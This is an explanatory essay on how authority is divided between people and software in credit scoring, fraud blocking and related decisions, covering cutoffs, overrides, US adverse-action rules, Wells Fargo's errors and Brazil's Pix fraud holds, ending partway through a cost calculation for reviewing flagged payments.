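# Human authority over automated decisions in credit, fraud and insurance

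## Predictions, decisions and the authority to act

Lenders, payment companies and insurers use statistical models to estimate how likely a borrower is to default, whether a payment is fraudulent, or what a claim should cost. An estimate affects the customer only when a person or a program acts on it, for example by refusing the loan, blocking the payment or turning down the claim. Firms divide this work between people and software in very different ways. Human authority over automated decisions is the extent to which people, rather than software, decide what happens to the customer. This authority can be hard to locate because a single case usually involves several people and at least one program.

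### One loan application

On 4 May 2009 a loan officer at a major European bank entered an application for a consumer loan of EUR 4,000. The officer recorded a net income of EUR 1,900 a month and existing debts of EUR 23,000. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) used the bank's unusually complete archive of such applications to study how its staff behaved in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*. The bank's rating system could draw on an outside credit score, traits such as age and sex, any savings account or earlier loan at the bank, and a summary of income, expenses, assets and debts. It combined these into a single *score*, a model's numerical estimate about a case, which ranged from 1, the best, to 24, the worst.

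This customer's score was 12. The bank's *cutoff*, the score at which the action changes from approval to refusal, was 11, so the system rejected the application automatically. The officer had no power to *override* the system, which means deciding to depart from what the score or rule indicates.

The officer supplied the data. The rating model turned the data into a score, and whoever built the model had decided how much each component counted. Senior management had in effect made the decision by setting the cutoff, and software carried out the refusal. The bank had accepted ratings of 14 or better until 31 December 2008. On 1 January 2009 management tightened the limit to 11 because it was worried about the European economy. A customer with a rating of 12 would therefore have qualified about four months earlier with the same finances.

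The officer then raised the income to EUR 1,950, cut the debts to EUR 10,000 and requested a new score, which was an acceptable 11. Next, the officer manually rejected the loan and changed the debts to EUR 19,000. The application failed again, so the officer changed the debts back to EUR 10,000 and booked the loan. Berg and colleagues treat this as a striking case of manipulation, since the final change was clearly not made to correct a typing error.

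### Action authority and its neighbours

*Action authority* is both the permission and the technical ability to make a decision take effect, such as refusing a loan or blocking an account. An employee whose job includes approving loans lacks action authority over a rejected file if their screen has no working "approve" button for it. At the European bank, the cutoff rule had action authority over refusals, and the officer had it over approvals, but only after the score had passed the cutoff.

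The rule's authority comes from managers, who wrote it and can rewrite it. But it matters a good deal to the applicant that the rule could act on that authority alone, as no manager looked at the EUR 4,000 application before the refusal took effect.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) similarly separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution in newer systems. It also lists "action rights" separately from rights to read data, draw inferences and use software tools. The paper presents these terms as its own working vocabulary. In practice, the distinctions allow a firm to let a program read all its files without letting it change any.

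Action authority is different from the ability to cause an outcome or to stop an action. The officer could not approve a rejected loan, yet caused this one to go through by typing a false figure. The officer could also abandon any application, including one that had passed, and so could veto approvals but not refusals. If the system wrongly rejected an applicant, nobody in the branch could help without tampering with the data.

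Legal responsibility can fall on people even further from individual decisions. In 2022, a US regulator acted against the bank Wells Fargo over faulty software and account freezes. The regulator's order gave ultimate responsibility for the bank's compliance to its board of directors, which does not handle individual accounts.

### Holding the right to decide without controlling the result

Economists have a pair of terms for this. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. In their model a superior and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is worth doing. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. A superior who has learned enough picks the project she prefers. One who has not accepts the subordinate's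 proposal, because her own uninformed choice would probably be worse. The subordinate's proposal therefore settles the matter with probability

(1 − *E*) × *e*.

If a superior has time to understand one case in ten and a subordinate understands nine in ten, the subordinate has real authority in 81% of cases, even though the superior could reverse any of those decisions. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift control to subordinates in this way.

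I expect the model's arithmetic to apply to a reviewer who has a few minutes for each file and a score at the top of the screen, even though the model is about people whose interests differ and a score has no interests. The preferences of the people who built the scoring model and set the cutoff would then prevail.

Staff targets can also determine results. Officers at the European bank could earn a bonus of up to 25% of their fixed salary, based on the volume and terms of the loans they made. Defaults did not reduce the bonus. Getting a loan over the cutoff was worth about 20 times as much to an officer as improving its rating by one notch, and the bank ranked its officers at least weekly. Management tightened the cutoff in January 2009 but did not change the sales targets, so officers had to meet the same targets with fewer eligible customers.

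Berg and colleagues studied 242,011 applications, for which officers had requested 442,255 scores. Repeat requests jumped just beyond the cutoff, and when the cutoff moved from 14 to 11, the jump moved with it. Honest corrections could explain some repeats, but they should make the ratings more accurate. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of attempts was instead associated with a 10–15% rise in default rates, after controls for loan, customer and officer. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), a later version of the study, puts the cost at 1.5 percentage points of return on equity. The bank had removed its officers' discretion over the lending decision, but they regained some of it through the data they entered.

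Pay had a similar effect in a controlled experiment inside another firm. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) examines loan officers whose employer moved them from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. Origination rates rose by 31%, loan sizes by 15% and default rates by 28%.

### Three routes from output to action

A model's output can affect a customer through an employee who sees it on a dashboard. For example, an insurance employee might see an estimate or a recommendation beside a claim, then approve or reject the claim. The employee has the authority to act, but it is an open question how much the model's output influences the decision.

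The output can also feed into a rule, as at the European bank. Software compares the score with the cutoff and acts on the result. People influence the decision beforehand, when they write the rule, and afterwards, if they review the result.

The output can also place a case in a *review queue*, a list of cases that software has set aside for a person to decide. Fraud departments work this way, and the effect on customers depends largely on what happens to their money during the review. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2022) describes one such arrangement at Wells Fargo, which accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. From at least 2011 until October 2016, an automated system picked out accounts with suspect deposits for employees to review. When the bank believed a deposit was fraudulent, it typically froze the whole account and the customer's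 other accounts. This affected more than a million customers, who went without their money for at least two weeks on average. The bank later switched, where it could, to lesser measures such as holding only the suspect deposit.

The CFPB's press release attributes the account freezes to a faulty automated filter, while the order mentions employee review. Both descriptions can be accurate. Employees may have looked at each case, but the filter determined which cases they saw, and a standing practice had already set how severe the response would be. The bureau's findings don't show how often employees cleared flagged accounts, which would be the most useful figure to have.

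Many firms combine the routes. A lender can let a rule approve the strongest applications and refuse the weakest, and send the rest to a queue.

### Stages of automation and levels of authority

Engineers in other fields faced the same problem before it became prominent in finance. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposed a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. The framework divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

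The EUR 4,000 loan shows why it helps to separate the stages, because calling the whole process "automated" or "human" would hide most of how the work was divided. A person did most of the information gathering, software did all of the analysis, and a fixed rule chose between refusal and eligibility. In the last stage, software carried out refusals and the officer booked approvals.

For the stages of choosing and acting, the framework uses a scale from 1, where a human does everything, to 10, where the computer decides and acts alone. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a review of farm robots, restates two of the middle levels. At level 4, the machine suggests an alternative and the human remains free to choose another. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto the action before the machine goes ahead. An inattentive reviewer therefore leaves a case undecided at level 4 but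 lets the action through at level 6.

EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports an objection, from a paper by David Kaber, that levels of automation "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes". In lending, too, someone who knows that a bank's software works at level 6 still does not know who set the length of the veto period or who is responsible for a refusal that nobody vetoed.

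Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, offers a shorter scale for AI agents, systems built on a language model that plan steps and use software tools to carry them out. It has four levels of delegated authority, which look like this for a credit agent:

| Level | What the agent does in credit origination |
|---|---|
| Assist | Retrieves credit data |
| Recommend | Recommends terms |
| Act with approval | Issues terms that a person has approved |
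| Act autonomously | Approves, denies or prices the loan |

Action authority stays with a person in the first two rows. In the third, the agent has the technical ability to act but needs a person's permission, and in the last it has both the ability and the permission. Han's main point is that the same model can be in any row. An agent that summarises an applicant's file leaves the lending decision to a human reviewer. If the bank lets that agent deny the loan, the bank must later be able to explain and defend the denial, which requires much better records.

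A simple system can have a high level of authority. In 2009 the European bank's cutoff refused applicants without anyone's approval, which would put it in the bottom row for refusals. But management had fixed the rule in advance, whereas an autonomous agent works out at least part of its response case by case.

### From the loan officer to the decision engine

Underwriting is the lender's judgement of whether the risk of a loan is acceptable. For decades, mortgage underwriters made this judgement by considering what Duke University (2021) calls the "three Cs": credit, capacity and collateral. Roughly, these are the borrower's record of repayment, the income available to repay, and the property that secures the loan. One person could gather the facts, weigh them and decide whether to lend.

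Bill Fair and Earl Isaac founded the company now known as FICO in 1956, and two years later developed the first commercial scorecard, for a finance company in St. Louis. A scorecard assigns points to facts about an applicant and adds them up. Poon (2017) traces the firm's products from application scorecards customised for individual lenders, through scorecards for pre-screening, to the credit bureau score. Poon argues that these products had quite different effects on the market, although all grew out of the same basic device.

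Computers also changed what lenders knew. According to Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms*, computers' limited memory led credit bureaus to keep facts such as the number of credit cards a person held and drop impressions such as how responsible the borrower seemed. In 1974 the Equal Credit Opportunity Act made it illegal in the United States to refuse credit because of sex or marital status, and in 1976 Congress added race, religion and other grounds. The law gave lenders another reason to prefer a method they could write down. The general-purpose FICO score followed in 1989, according to American Express' *When Did Credit Scores Start?* A lender that relied on it was using a prediction that an outside company had designed.

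Mortgage lenders later adopted automated underwriting, in which software assesses the whole application. In the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Credit Scoring Overview*, an executive of Freddie Mac, which buys mortgages from lenders, credited scoring and automated underwriting with speed, accuracy and fair treatment. By the mid-2000s, businesses were using the term "decision management" for the wider practice of combining predictive models with written rules. The software that applies those rules is often called a decision engine.

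### Predictable software and correct rules

The rules in a decision engine usually run as *deterministic software*, which follows fixed written instructions and so always gives the same result for the same input. This gives a bank advantages it doesn't get from a tired loan officer: it can test a rule before using it, rerun an old case and get the same answer, and show an examiner the line that produced a refusal.

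But the guarantee covers only the step from input to result. At the European bank, the rule worked as written when it passed a customer with EUR 10,000 of debts, but the debts were false. The score can also change while the rule stays the same. In an experiment on FICO credit data, Han found that a routine refresh of the model moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the threshold. Someone with only the refreshed model could not reproduce the original denial.

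Sometimes the rule itself is wrong, and a system that applies it predictably repeats the mistake. Wells Fargo used software to decide which struggling mortgage borrowers qualified for easier terms, and an error in its formulas overstated the attorneys' fees used in the calculation. *A Wells Fargo Error Led to 545 Mistaken Home Foreclosures* (Reints, 2018) reported the bank's count that 870 customers were wrongly refused, of whom about 545 lost their homes to foreclosure. The CFPB's later order, which counts incorrect outcomes more broadly, covers about 3,200 accounts and some $77.2 million in compensation.

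The bank had noticed the problem in late 2013. Its staff reviewed it, concluded that the error did not affect borrowers' chances of getting easier terms, and tried to correct the calculation. In March 2018 the bank found that the correction had not worked and that it was still failing to offer some borrowers the modifications they qualified for.

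## How a credit score becomes an approval or a refusal

The faulty formula at Wells Fargo was one part of a longer sequence. In consumer lending, a decision engine typically checks whether the applicant is eligible, gets a score, compares it with a cutoff, sets a price, refers doubtful cases to an underwriter and sends a notice. The order varies, and many lenders combine or skip steps. Different people control each step, and most of them never see an application.

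### From application to notice

Some facts lead to a refusal whatever the score. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary on US credit rules, gives the examples of a declared bankruptcy, a bad history with the same lender and being a minor. Credit policy managers choose these eligibility rules, and software applies them.

To build a scorecard, a modeller collects a sample of past customers, sorts them into good and bad accounts, and looks for the facts that best separate the two groups. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024) is a chapter in a manual on credit card lending that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many US banks, writes for its examiners. The chapter, whose text dates from March 2007, puts a normal sample at 1,000 or more accounts of each kind, plus about 750 rejected applicants. Nobody knows whether the rejected applicants would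 have repaid, so the modeller has to make assumptions about them, a procedure called reject inference. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a bad account. The definition differs between banks, but lenders to low-risk customers often include any account that has fallen 90 days behind.

The choice of scorecard affects who gets a loan. *The Influence of Bureau Scores, Customized Scores, and Judgmental Review* compared three ways of assessing one bank's applications: its custom scorecard, a credit bureau's score and a model of judgemental review. The custom scorecard led to the largest gap in refusal rates between high-income applicants and those with low or moderate incomes.

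Management then sets the cutoff. A bank may have several, each for a different group of customers. It may also set two limits on one score and have people decide the applications that fall between them. Some card issuers use two separate scores, for example one from the application and one from a credit bureau. Applicants who pass both get a card, and those who fail both are refused. Management has to choose a policy for applicants who pass only one, which it can do sensibly only if it has tracked past losses for each combination of scores.

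The score often determines the interest rate and the credit limit too. A lender can charge a risky customer more instead of refusing, so the price and the cutoff depend on each other. The FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024), another chapter of the manual, notes that subprime loans can be profitable despite high losses if the price is high enough.

Control over a step in general is different from control over it in a single case. A typical division looks like this:

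| Step | Who decides how it works | Who can change the result for one applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility rules | Credit policy managers | Usually nobody, unless the lender allows exceptions |
| Score | Model developers, in-house or at a vendor | Nobody directly, but whoever enters the data can affect it |
| Cutoff | Senior management | An underwriter with the power to override |
| Price | Management | Staff with discretion over rates, if there are any |
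| Referral | Management, by choosing which cases to refer | The underwriter who gets the case |
| Notice | Regulators and the lender's compliance staff | Nobody, since the reasons must match the actual decision |

### Deriving the cutoff

Suppose a lender earns *g* on a loan that the customer repays and loses *L* on a loan that defaults. If the probability of default is *p*, the expected profit on the loan is

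(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *L*.

Lending pays when this is greater than zero, which means that *g* must exceed *p* × (*g* + *L*). The condition for approval is therefore

*p* < *g* / (*g* + *L*).

If a repaid loan earns $600 and a default costs $7,400, the cutoff is 600 / 8,000, or 7.5%. The lender needs a little over 12 repaid loans to make up for one default.

The model estimates *p*, the probability of default, but the cutoff depends only on the gain *g* and the loss *L*. The gain depends on factors such as the interest rate and the lender's cost of borrowing, and the loss depends on the size of the loan and how much the lender can recover. The cutoff can therefore change while the model stays the same. The table shows what happens to two applicants, one with a 6.5% probability of default and one with 9%.

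| Situation | *g* | *L* | Cutoff | Applicant at 6.5% | Applicant at 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $600 | $7,400 | 7.5% | Approve | Refuse |
| Lender's borrowing costs rise | $400 | $7,400 | 5.1% | Refuse | Refuse |
| Lender charges more | $900 | $7,400 | 10.8% | Approve | Approve |
| Recoveries get worse | $600 | $9,400 | 6.0% | Refuse | Refuse |
| Recoveries improve | $600 | $5,400 | 10.0% | Approve | Approve |

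Each applicant's probability of default is the same in every row. (The table leaves out the possibility that a higher price might make default more likely.) The European bank made this kind of change when it tightened its cutoff in 2009.

The FDIC describes the same trade-off. Management estimates how much revenue it would gain by approving more people and how much the extra bad accounts would cost, and often considers marketing and customer service expenses too. A common alternative is to adjust the cutoff until losses on the whole portfolio meet a target. This can produce a different cutoff, because the 7.5% in the example applies to the riskiest person the lender should approve, and the average default rate among all approved customers would be lower. A manager who mistook 7.5% for an acceptable average would approve people on whom the lender expects to lose money.

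The formula also needs a true probability, but most scores only rank applicants by risk. Lenders convert scores into probabilities with an odds chart, which shows what share of past borrowers at each score went bad. In an example from the FDIC, a credit bureau's chart predicts that 1 in 20 customers with a certain score will go bad, but at one bank 5 in 20 do. With the figures above, a lender that relied on the bureau's chart would expect to earn $200 on each of these customers but would lose $1,400 on each. Its cutoff could therefore be badly wrong even if the score ranked applicants correctly.

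Using one value of *L* for everybody is a simplification too, since scores generally don't predict how much a lender will lose on a default.

A well-estimated cutoff doesn't determine how much loss a lender should tolerate. In the San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003), the fair-lending researcher Dan Immergluck considers a lender that could reduce racial disparities by lowering its threshold but would lose more money. He asks whether the lender, the regulator or the market should decide when the losses are too high. The derivation can't answer that question because it assumes that the lender should approve every loan it expects to profit from and refuse all others.

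### Overrides in both directions

If higher scores are better, a lender makes a low-side override by approving someone who scored below the cutoff, and a high-side override by refusing someone who scored above it. Either can be justified, because an underwriter may know something that the scorecard leaves out. Immergluck's example is a history of paying rent, which some scoring systems didn't consider.

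Bank supervisors are nonetheless wary of overrides. In the FDIC's view, a high volume of them amounts to having no cutoff. The lender bases its loss expectations on the score, and those expectations no longer hold once staff approve people on other grounds. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 1997), which supervises national banks, likewise listed excessive overrides among the practices that can undermine a scoring model. The FDIC does accept that overrides may rise for a while when a bank switches to a new system that its staff don't yet trust.

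Lenders record overrides partly to find out whether their underwriters improve on the score's decisions. They can see whether a customer approved through a low-side override repays the loan, but a high-side override produces no loan, so nobody learns whether the refusal was a mistake. FICO's *Model Management Best Practices* suggests that lenders with many high-side overrides approve a small portion of these cases to see how they turn out. It also recommends giving every override a specific reason code and getting rid of vague ones such as "miscellaneous".

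In low-side overrides, underwriters presumably approve the most promising of the applicants who scored below the cutoff. If those customers repay, it suggests that the underwriters chose well, but it doesn't show that the lender could safely lower the cutoff for everyone.

Good published figures on override rates are scarce. BankersOnline, an advice site for bank staff, reported as "word on the street" that OCC examiners looked more closely at lenders with more than 10% overrides, but noted that the written examination procedures contained no such limit. In *Pricing and UW exception management for FL purpose*, a contributor to the site's forum described a bank that had moved to automated underwriting. The bank allowed 15% low-side and 10% high-side overrides during a six-month trial, then cut the limits to 10% and 5%. Both accounts are anecdotal, and neither gives the denominator for its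 percentages. If 200 of 1,000 applications fail and staff approve 20 of them anyway, the low-side rate is 10% of failed applications but 2% of all applications.

The San Francisco Fed told its contributors that a high override rate suggests the scoring system doesn't fit the lender's actual policy. A low rate is harder to interpret. Immergluck pointed out that a lender could leave overrides to its mortgage brokers and so have few or none in its own records. The European bank would have recorded no low-side overrides, despite what its officers did with the data.

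Overrides can also undo the even treatment that a score is supposed to provide. The Justice Department's *United States of America v. Deposit Guaranty National Bank* concerned home improvement loans that a bank in the southern United States handled between 1995 and 1998. The bank scored about two-thirds of the applications but gave loan officers broad discretion to override the result in either direction. According to the complaint, the officers applied inconsistent criteria and kept poor records, and the bank didn't monitor them adequately.

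The bank refused 8.9% of white applicants and 32.0% of African-American applicants. Those figures cover all the home improvement loans, including ones the bank did not score, and don't adjust for differences in finances. For the scored loans, the government alleged that African-American applicants were at least three times as likely to be rejected as similar white applicants. Under a settlement, the bank agreed to pay $3 million. It also agreed, as the Justice Department later reported, to adopt its new parent bank's "objective underwriting system" at all its former branches, taking discretion away from the branch staff.

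### Scores and judgement under Regulation B

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers both scorecards and underwriters, but Regulation B, which implements it, distinguishes between them. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates an applicant "mechanically", using key facts about the person and the transaction. A system that meets four further criteria counts as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". Under the commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the lender must keep checking the system against its own data and adjust it if it no longer predicts risk soundly. Every other system, including a poorly validated scorecard, is "judgmental".

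The distinction matters most for age, where a lender has more freedom to use a tested statistical pattern than an employee's opinion. A lender with a qualifying scorecard can give a 25-year-old fewer points than a 45-year-old because of age alone. The main restriction, set out in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.6*, is that applicants aged 62 or over must get at least as many points as the best-treated younger group. An underwriter may not refuse the same 25-year-old for being 25, and can consider age only where it helps assess something else about an applicant, such as whether someone close to retirement will have enough income to finish repaying the loan.

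If a lender assesses how reliable an applicant's part-time earnings, alimony or public benefits are, it must look at that person's actual circumstances and can't rely on statistics about a group. This also applies to scoring systems.

Many lenders combine a scorecard with an underwriter's review, and each part follows its own rules. The scorecard keeps its legal status when a review is added, but the underwriter can't use age the way the scorecard can. These rules concern how the lender reaches its decision, whereas European law can treat producing a score as a decision in itself, as the EU's highest court held in the SCHUFA case.

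### Which reasons the applicant receives

In an *adverse action notice*, a US lender tells an applicant that it has refused them and either gives its main reasons or says that they have the right to ask for them. The lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Under Regulation B, it isn't enough to tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score or that the lender refused them under its internal policies.

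When a lender refuses an applicant because of their score, it has to identify which factors lowered the score most. Under the CFPB's commentary, the lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed or with the average for all applicants. The factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average become the reasons for the refusal. The lender can also use any other method that gives similar results. The choice of method can change the reasons, as with a hypothetical applicant who scores 180 points where the cutoff is 200.

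| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 66 | 88 |
| Existing debts | 40 | 58 | 62 |
| Time at address | 30 | 40 | 42 |
| Time in job | 50 | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 180 | 202 | 232 |

Compared with people who just passed, this applicant's biggest shortfalls are in existing debts (18 points) and time at address (10). Compared with everybody, the biggest shortfalls are in payment history (28) and existing debts (22). A lender that gave two reasons would give this applicant a different pair depending on which comparison it used, but a lender that gave three would give the same three either way. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but suggests that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

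The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor hurt the applicant. The notice can list "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. But if a factor was a main reason for the refusal, the lender must name it, even if its connection to repayment is obscure, as with the age of the applicant's car.

When a lender combines a score with an underwriter's judgement, the reasons it gives for a refusal must come from the part that produced the refusal. Some lenders score every application first. If the score leads directly to a refusal, the notice must give factors that were scored. If the applicant passes but an underwriter then refuses because of high debts, the notice must give the debts, even if the scorecard also counted them. If the score falls in a middle band between passing and failing, and an underwriter then refuses, the reasons must come from both the score and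 the underwriter's assessment. If an eligibility rule, such as one on bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name the specific fact that triggered it.

A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score in refusing an applicant to disclose the score and up to four key factors behind it (sometimes five). Sending these doesn't satisfy Regulation B, because a bureau's score may be only one input to the lender's decision, and the factors that lowered the score may not be the reasons for the refusal.

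To comply, a lender has to know which part of its engine refused each applicant, which it can't learn from software that stores only the final result. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, over alleged failures of this kind and several others. National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI Based Fair Lending Violations* reports an allegation that limitations in the system's design led to notices that lacked the real reasons for refusal. Underwriters could also allegedly override the models without any written policy.

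According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts AG reaches settlement with student loan company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025), the attorney general also alleged that Earnest used a "Knockout Rule" to refuse applicants automatically because of their immigration status. Earnest denied the allegations but agreed in the settlement to drop the rule, adopt written policies on its use of AI and test its lending for fairness every year. The federal commentary allows lenders to consider immigration status, so the state pushed Earnest further than the federal rules seem to require.

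### Federal changes in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB issued two circulars on how the duty to give reasons applies to complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders had to give specific and accurate reasons even if their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons easily. Circular 2023-03 added that a lender couldn't pick the closest item from the regulation's sample form if that item didn't reflect the actual reason. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

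The withdrawal removed the CFPB's official statement on how the regulation applies to models that are hard to explain, but left the regulation in place. Lenders must still give specific reasons that accurately describe the factors they considered or scored, with no exception for such models. The CFPB may now be less inclined to enforce that requirement when lenders use them.

The bureau then amended Regulation B itself in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July, but left the section on adverse action notices unchanged. The most important change for cutoffs is that the rule removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral practice that disproportionately disadvantaged a protected group without adequate justification. Under the new commentary, neutral criteria are a problem only if the lender designed or applied them as proxies, intending to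 favour or disadvantage people based on protected characteristics.

The bureau's reading of the Act therefore weakens any challenge to a high cutoff on the grounds that it excludes many more Black than white applicants. The bureau argued that Congress did not write an effects test into the Act, and that fear of liability might push lenders to consider race in designing their policies. Opponents replied that such claims matter more as lenders come to depend on AI, which can produce disparities no one intended. Their practical point seems strong to me, but the legal question depends on how courts read the statute. The Supreme Court has not ruled on it, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau. For home loans, the Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact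 claims.

### What the applicant cannot see

Scorecards and fixed cutoffs made lending more consistent from branch to branch, and they let the lender name the factors behind a refusal. The lender can also check the scores by comparing default rates at each one, which is much harder to do with loan officers' individual judgements. The FDIC considers well-designed models usually more reliable than subjective methods. Deposit Guaranty shows what can happen when a lender has a score but doesn't require its staff to follow it.

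The notice, however, explains only part of the decision. Suppose management raises its estimate of the loss on a default from $7,400 to $9,400. The lender now refuses the applicant with a 6.5% probability of default, whom it would have approved the day before. The notice might accurately list existing debts and time at address, since the applicant lost points on both. But the applicant had the same debts and address the day before. The lender refused the applicant because the cutoff changed, and it doesn't have to mention that in the notice.

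The model only estimated the applicant's risk, and managers decided that the risk was too high, though the applicant might reasonably conclude that the model had found them unfit to borrow. Bank examiners can see the managers' decision because the FDIC tells them to review cutoffs and odds charts. They review these mainly to assess how much risk the bank is taking, rather than whether it turns away too many people who would have repaid.

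A lender can refuse many applicants who would have repaid. With the original cutoff of 7.5%, it refuses everyone with an 8% probability of default. If the estimate is right, 92 out of every 100 of those people would have repaid the loan.

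## How fraud alerts become blocked accounts or cases for review

A lender can usually take hours or days to decide on an application, but a payment company has a second or two because the customer is waiting at a till or for a transfer to go through. Fraud is also much rarer than default, and a payment company may be looking for one bad payment in a thousand. Most firms therefore let software act first and have people check a small share of the cases.

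### From payment to queue

When a customer makes a payment, a model scores its fraud risk within milliseconds, using facts such as the amount, the device and the customer's usual behaviour. Software then applies a rule to the score. A typical rule allows payments with low scores, blocks those with very high scores and challenges some in between, for example by asking the customer for a code sent to their phone. The software can also hold a payment or freeze an account, and put the case in a review queue. Fraud managers choose the thresholds, much as credit managers choose a cutoff.

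Pix, the instant payment system run by Brazil's central bank, has unusually clear rules for handling suspicious transfers. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) describes these rules and simulates how they work. Before sending a transfer, the payer's bank looks up the receiving account in a central directory, which shows the account's age, its recent activity and any fraud markers from other institutions. The bank can then let the payment pass, refuse it, or hold it for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night while an analyst investigates. If nobody has decided by then, the payment goes through.

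The analyst therefore has action authority over a held payment only until the deadline. This is close to level 6 on the automation scale of Parasuraman and colleagues, where the system acts unless a person vetoes the action within a limited time. A firm can instead keep the money frozen until somebody decides, but a slow queue then hurts honest customers, as happened with the account freezes at Wells Fargo.

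### Why software acts first

Pix handled 5.94 billion transactions a month in 2025. Each one settles within seconds, and the payer's bank can't reverse it afterwards. A victim can report the fraud, and the receiving bank then blocks whatever is left in the account. In 2025 this procedure returned only 9% of the money in the claims that banks accepted, mainly because the accounts no longer held enough. Zeimarani and colleagues describe a case from central bank training material in which the accounts that received money from five victims passed it on within two to four minutes. R$863,000 moved through four layers of accounts in under five hours. An analyst who opened the alert ten minutes after such a payment would have been too late to block the money in the first account.

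A wrong block is easier to undo, since the bank can release the payment after someone checks it. The customer may already have missed a bill or left a shop without their purchase, but the bank can usually limit the damage by reviewing the payment quickly. This difference is the main argument for letting software act on suspicion alone, and it justifies only temporary action.

People still do the slower work. An analyst compares the payment with the customer's history, looks for linked accounts, may phone the customer, and decides whether to release the money. Investigators must also document their evidence and reasoning well enough to convince others, including the police, according to *FAA Framework* (2025), an attempt to automate much of this work for card fraud. Somebody must then decide whether to report the suspicion to the authorities. In the United States, a bank generally has 30 days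 from detecting suspicious activity to file a report, so this decision doesn't have to be made in milliseconds. The bank may not tell the customer about the report.

A suspicion of fraud can also affect a customer for years. Since September 2025, Brazilian institutions have been able to mark their own customers as involved in fraud. An institution that does so must reject all of the customer's Pix payments, incoming and outgoing, except returns. The mark lasts five years. Institutions could impose this block for nearly a year before a central bank resolution of September 2026 gave customers the right to contest the mark and get a decision within seven days. The resolution also required a well-founded suspicion and made the institution responsible for the mark.

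### A million payments

Because fraud is rare, most alerts concern honest customers even when the model is good. If 1,000 out of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent, a model that catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest payments will produce 800 correct alerts and 4,995 false ones.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 4,995 | 5,795 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 994,005 | 994,205 |
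| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The 4,995 honest payments that were flagged are *false positives*. Only 800 of the 5,795 alerts, or about one in seven, are fraud. Reviewing every alert at ten minutes each would take about 966 hours, or a month of full-time work for six people.

The model's 99.5% accuracy is a poor measure of how well it detects fraud, because a model that never flagged a payment would be 99.9% accurate and catch no fraud.

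If the model caught 90% of frauds instead of 80%, the share of alerts that are fraud would rise only from 14% to 15%. Halving the false positive rate instead would raise that share from 14% to 24% and shrink the queue to about 3,300 cases.

When fraud is rarer, a larger share of alerts are false. In 2025, Brazilian banks accepted fraud claims on 0.0056% of Pix transactions, or 56 per million, excluding unreported fraud. With the same model, fewer than 1 in 100 alerts would be fraud. Pix as a whole would generate about 30 million alerts a month, which would take five million hours to review. Banks therefore have to set a much stricter threshold, which means missing more fraud.

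*Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (2026) fixes the number of transactions that staff can review within the response time and looks for the model that finds the most fraud within that number. It also proposes building this limit into the model's training, instead of the usual practice of training the model first and adjusting the threshold later.

When analysts work matters as well as how many there are. In their Pix simulation, Zeimarani and colleagues found that on the original roster, 52% of alerts under one fixed rule expired before an analyst decided them, and more held payments went through by default than analysts decided. Scheduling the same staff hours to match when alerts arrived cut the share that expired to 2%. The researchers assumed how accurate the simulated analysts were, so the study is better evidence about queues than about how well people judge fraud.

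### Which payments deserve a review

The engineer C.-K. Chow studied a similar choice in machines that read printed characters. When a machine can't make out a character, it can guess, or it can decline to answer and leave the character to a person. Declining is worse than a correct answer but better than a mistake. Chow's rule, known as the *reject option*, is that the machine should decline whenever its best guess has a higher expected loss than declining.

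For fraud, suppose that a missed fraud costs the bank $500, a wrong block costs $40 and a review costs $5, which is ten minutes at $30 an hour. If *p* is the probability that a payment is fraudulent, the expected costs are:

- 500 × *p* for allowing the payment
- 40 × (1 − *p*) for blocking it
- 5 for sending it to an analyst who never makes mistakes

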